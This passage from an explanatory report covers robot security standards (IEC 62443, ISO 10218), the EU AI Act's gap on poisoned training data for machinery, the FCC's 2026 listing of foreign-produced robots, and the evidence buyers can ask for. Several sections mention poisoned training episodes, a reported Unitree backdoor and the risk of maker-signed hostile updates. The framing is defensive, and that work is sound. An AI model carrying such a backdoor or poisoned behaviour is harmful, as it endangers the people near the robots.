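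Makers sometimes advertise "IEC 62443 certified" without saying which part of the standard they mean. A certificate for part 4-1 is evidence of a decent development process, but a company with such a process can still sell a robot with a bad flaw. A certificate for part 4-2 applies to a named component, version and security level. Suppose a maker has a level 2 certificate for version 3.0 of its arm controller. A buyer who receives version 3.6 with a new cloud connection needs to know whether the certifier examined the changes. The certificate covers the cloud service only if it names that service.

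ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the fences and the surrounding machines. The 2025 edition adds security requirements, but only where security affects safety. A company therefore has to consider whether an intruder could change a speed limit or disable a protective stop, but not whether one could steal camera images. The standard does not cover home, medical or military robots.

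A maker's conformity with part 1 is weak evidence about a finished installation, because the company that installs the arm may add a remote maintenance link or loosen a speed limit. That company has to assess the result under part 2. Neither standard is a law, but a contract can make either one binding, and a regulator may accept conformity as evidence that a machine meets legal requirements.

### The gap for poisoned training data

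Almost none of these rules directly addresses data poisoning. The clearest EU text is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against attacks on their training data and pre-trained components. But in July 2026 the EU moved machinery out of the part of the act where Article 15 applies. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, only a few of the act's articles still apply to machinery, and they don't include Article 15 or Article 10, which covers the quality of training data.

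The requirements are supposed to return. EUROGIP reports that the Commission has to write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, makers may use standards developed under the AI Act to help show that their machines are safe, but this option doesn't oblige a careless maker to check its episodes.

Even after 2028, the requirements may leave out many robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3 (2026)* limits the requirements to AI systems that are high-risk because they are safety components. A model that detects people and stops an arm is an obvious safety component. A VLA model that steers a heavy arm could also be one, since its failure could endanger people, but a model that sorts parcels by colour almost certainly would not be. High-risk status also depends on whether the machine needs an outside assessment.

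The CRA requires makers to protect the integrity of data and programs, and a regulator could argue that this includes training data. But the CRA, IEC 62443 and ISO 10218 don't set a test for poisoned training episodes, so for now a buyer who cares about training data has to ask for evidence in the contract.

### The American listing of foreign-produced robots

The United States has instead restricted some robots based on where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves equipment that emits radio signals, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, after a group of executive agencies sent it a national security determination (FCC, 2026, public notice DA 26-786). Equipment on the list can't receive the FCC authorisation that most electronic products need before anyone may import or sell them.

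*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, sets out the definition. A robot is covered only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a mobile machine that can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, on commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
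- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- It has software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command. This includes firmware and the weights of a trained model (the numbers a model learns in training), whether they are on the robot or in the cloud.

The definition includes humanoids and quadrupeds, and the FCC has confirmed that it includes robot vacuums and mowers if they meet the conditions. It excludes stationary robots, such as industrial arms bolted to the floor, as well as connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles and medical devices. It also excludes drones, which have a separate entry on the list. Early legal advice differed on whether it covers warehouse vehicles that follow a fixed route. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List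 for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that the FCC clarified on 20 August that these vehicles may be covered.

"Foreign-produced" means that the robot fails the "domestic end product" test in American purchasing law. To pass, the maker has to build the robot in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all components, rising to 75% in 2029. (The National Law Review gives 70% for 2029, but Crowell & Moring and Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* both give 75%.) Suppose an American factory builds a robot from components that cost $2,000, of which $1,400 are domestic. The share is

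$1,400 ÷ $2,000 = 70%

so the robot passes until the end of 2028 and fails from 2029 unless the maker changes its suppliers.

A maker that fails the test can ask the Department of War for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots. The applicant must describe its ownership and supply chain and submit a plan to start or expand manufacturing in the United States. *FCC Widens Tech Crackdown to Humanoid Robots and Power Inverters* (National Law Review, 2026) therefore describes the process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than to a purely technical security audit, and notes that how much technical testing it involves is still unclear.

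The listing applies to new models. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) says that people may keep using robots they own, and that shops may keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised. The listing also does not affect federal government purchases.

An FCC waiver allows certain software changes, including security patches, for authorised models until at least 1 January 2029. If someone buys such a mower in April 2027 and expects to use it for eight years, the current waiver covers updates for less than two of those years, although the FCC may extend it. A maker needs a separate waiver before changing the hardware, for example to add a protected chip for its keys or an independent circuit that stops the blades. Wiley notes that the FCC has routinely granted such waivers for routers.

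### Is origin a good test of security?

The listing covers every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China. The determination warns that hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". It cites the DJI Romo flaw, UniPwn and a report of a possible backdoor in Unitree quadrupeds.

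The best argument for considering origin is that nearly every defence in the earlier sections assumes an honest maker. Robots accept updates with the maker's signature and commands from the maker's fleet service. If a government forced a company to send a harmful update, the signature would be genuine and two employees might well have approved it. A penetration test of the current firmware can't rule this out, because the maker can replace that firmware later. A government could also compel the maker to hand over camera images, which would require no change to the robot.

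The incidents cited in the determination only weakly support this argument. Outsiders could exploit the DJI and UniPwn flaws, and neither case shows that a maker or government used its own access to attack anyone. The Unitree backdoor is more relevant because it gave remote control through a maintenance service, though Unitree blamed a stolen key. American products, including Shark vacuums and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, have had similar flaws. The Shark flaw was in an access policy at a cloud provider, so moving production to the United States would not have fixed it.

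Supporters can answer that the listing doesn't favour American brands as such, because it also covers American companies' vacuums if they are built abroad. They can also argue that a patch can fix an accidental flaw in an American robot but can't remove a foreign government's power over a company. The second answer is stronger, but it concerns who controls the signing keys, the servers and the software team, whereas the domestic-content test measures the cost of parts. In the $2,000 robot above, the $600 of foreign parts could include the main computer and the radio, and the software could also come from abroad. A robot from a company in an allied country, with servers in the United States and an excellent security record, would fail the test.

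Another objection is that the listing does nothing about the many robots already in homes and workplaces. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* replies that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment did. This is a fair reply for humanoids, which are still rare, but much less convincing for robot vacuums. Policy Gradients also welcomes the listing as industrial policy, and the requirement for a manufacturing plan makes more sense for that purpose than for security.

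A robot's origin seems reasonable to consider when the buyer has to worry about a foreign government, as a police force or power company does. Even then, it is better to ask where the signing keys and servers are, and whether the robot works without connecting to its maker. For most other buyers, the attacker is more likely to be a criminal or a prankster, and they can learn very little from the robot's origin about how well it would resist one. In July the FCC also proposed that makers disclose inventories of their hardware and software, which would be a more direct check than origin.

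### Evidence to ask for before buying

A business buying dozens of robots can make the following evidence a condition of the contract. Each item should list the exact model and software version on offer.

| Evidence | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | A machine-readable list of components and versions, renewed with each update | "It runs Linux and ROS 2" |
| Proof of unique credentials | Results of an attempt to use one robot's credential on another customer's robot | "We use military-grade encryption" |
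| Penetration test report | The testers' names, dates, scope, findings and retests | A one-page letter saying that the robot passed |
| Support period | An end date for security updates, for both robot and cloud | "Lifetime support" |
| Dataset provenance | Sources of the base model and episodes for each model version | "We train on proprietary data" |
| Emergency-stop test under hostile commands | Every run, measured from outside, with the main software replaced | A video of someone pressing the button while the robot works normally |

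A buyer can compare the robot's software inventory with public records of flaws and with the dates on which support for each component ends. On a Unitree G1, this would have revealed the unsupported version of ROS 2. The CRA will require makers to keep an inventory but not to give it to customers, so the contract has to require them to share it. A complete inventory covers the phone app and the fleet service as well as the robot.

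**Proof of unique credentials.** Even if a maker truthfully says that each robot has its own certificate, the robots can still be easy to attack, as Shark vacuums were. The buyer should ask for the results of the test with two robots on different accounts, and can repeat it with the maker's permission. The test should include maintenance passwords, which makers tend to forget.

The scope of a **penetration test report** matters more than its conclusion. If the testers had three days and no access to the cloud service, a clean result means little. A report with no findings is also suspicious, given how quickly an AI tool found flaws in three other products. A report that lists ten flaws, the dates they were repaired and a second test confirming the repairs is more reassuring. The maker may reasonably ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or may withhold details of flaws that are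 still open.

The buyer should compare the date security support ends with how long it plans to use the robot. If a warehouse buys robots in 2027 to use for ten years and support ends in 2032, the robots will go without security updates for the last five years unless the warehouse replaces them early. "Lifetime" support often means support for the product's lifetime as the maker defines it. The maker should also explain what happens to the robot if its cloud service closes.

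**Dataset provenance.** One way to check a maker's records is to pick one episode from the training data and ask which model versions were trained on it and which robots have them. A maker with good records should be able to answer within a day, and one that can't will struggle to recall a poisoned model. Calling a dataset "proprietary" only means that the company owns it or keeps it secret. Hired operators or remote staff may still have recorded the data without anyone checking it. A maker that fine-tunes a public base model should name the model and its version.

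The buyer should ask to watch an emergency-stop test in which the robot receives hostile commands while using the buyer's own tools and loads. The test should include an attempt to restart the robot remotely after someone has pressed the button. An average stopping distance is weak evidence because the robot has to pass every run. A certificate for the button alone is also weak evidence if the main computer can override the circuit behind it.

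A household buying one vacuum lacks this bargaining power, but it can still look up the support period and the contact for reporting flaws, and search for how the maker handled its last publicly disclosed flaw. If a maker refuses to give a business one of the six items, the business should assume that protection is missing when it rates the risk. If the item concerns the emergency stop, for example, the business should keep people away from the robot while it is running.
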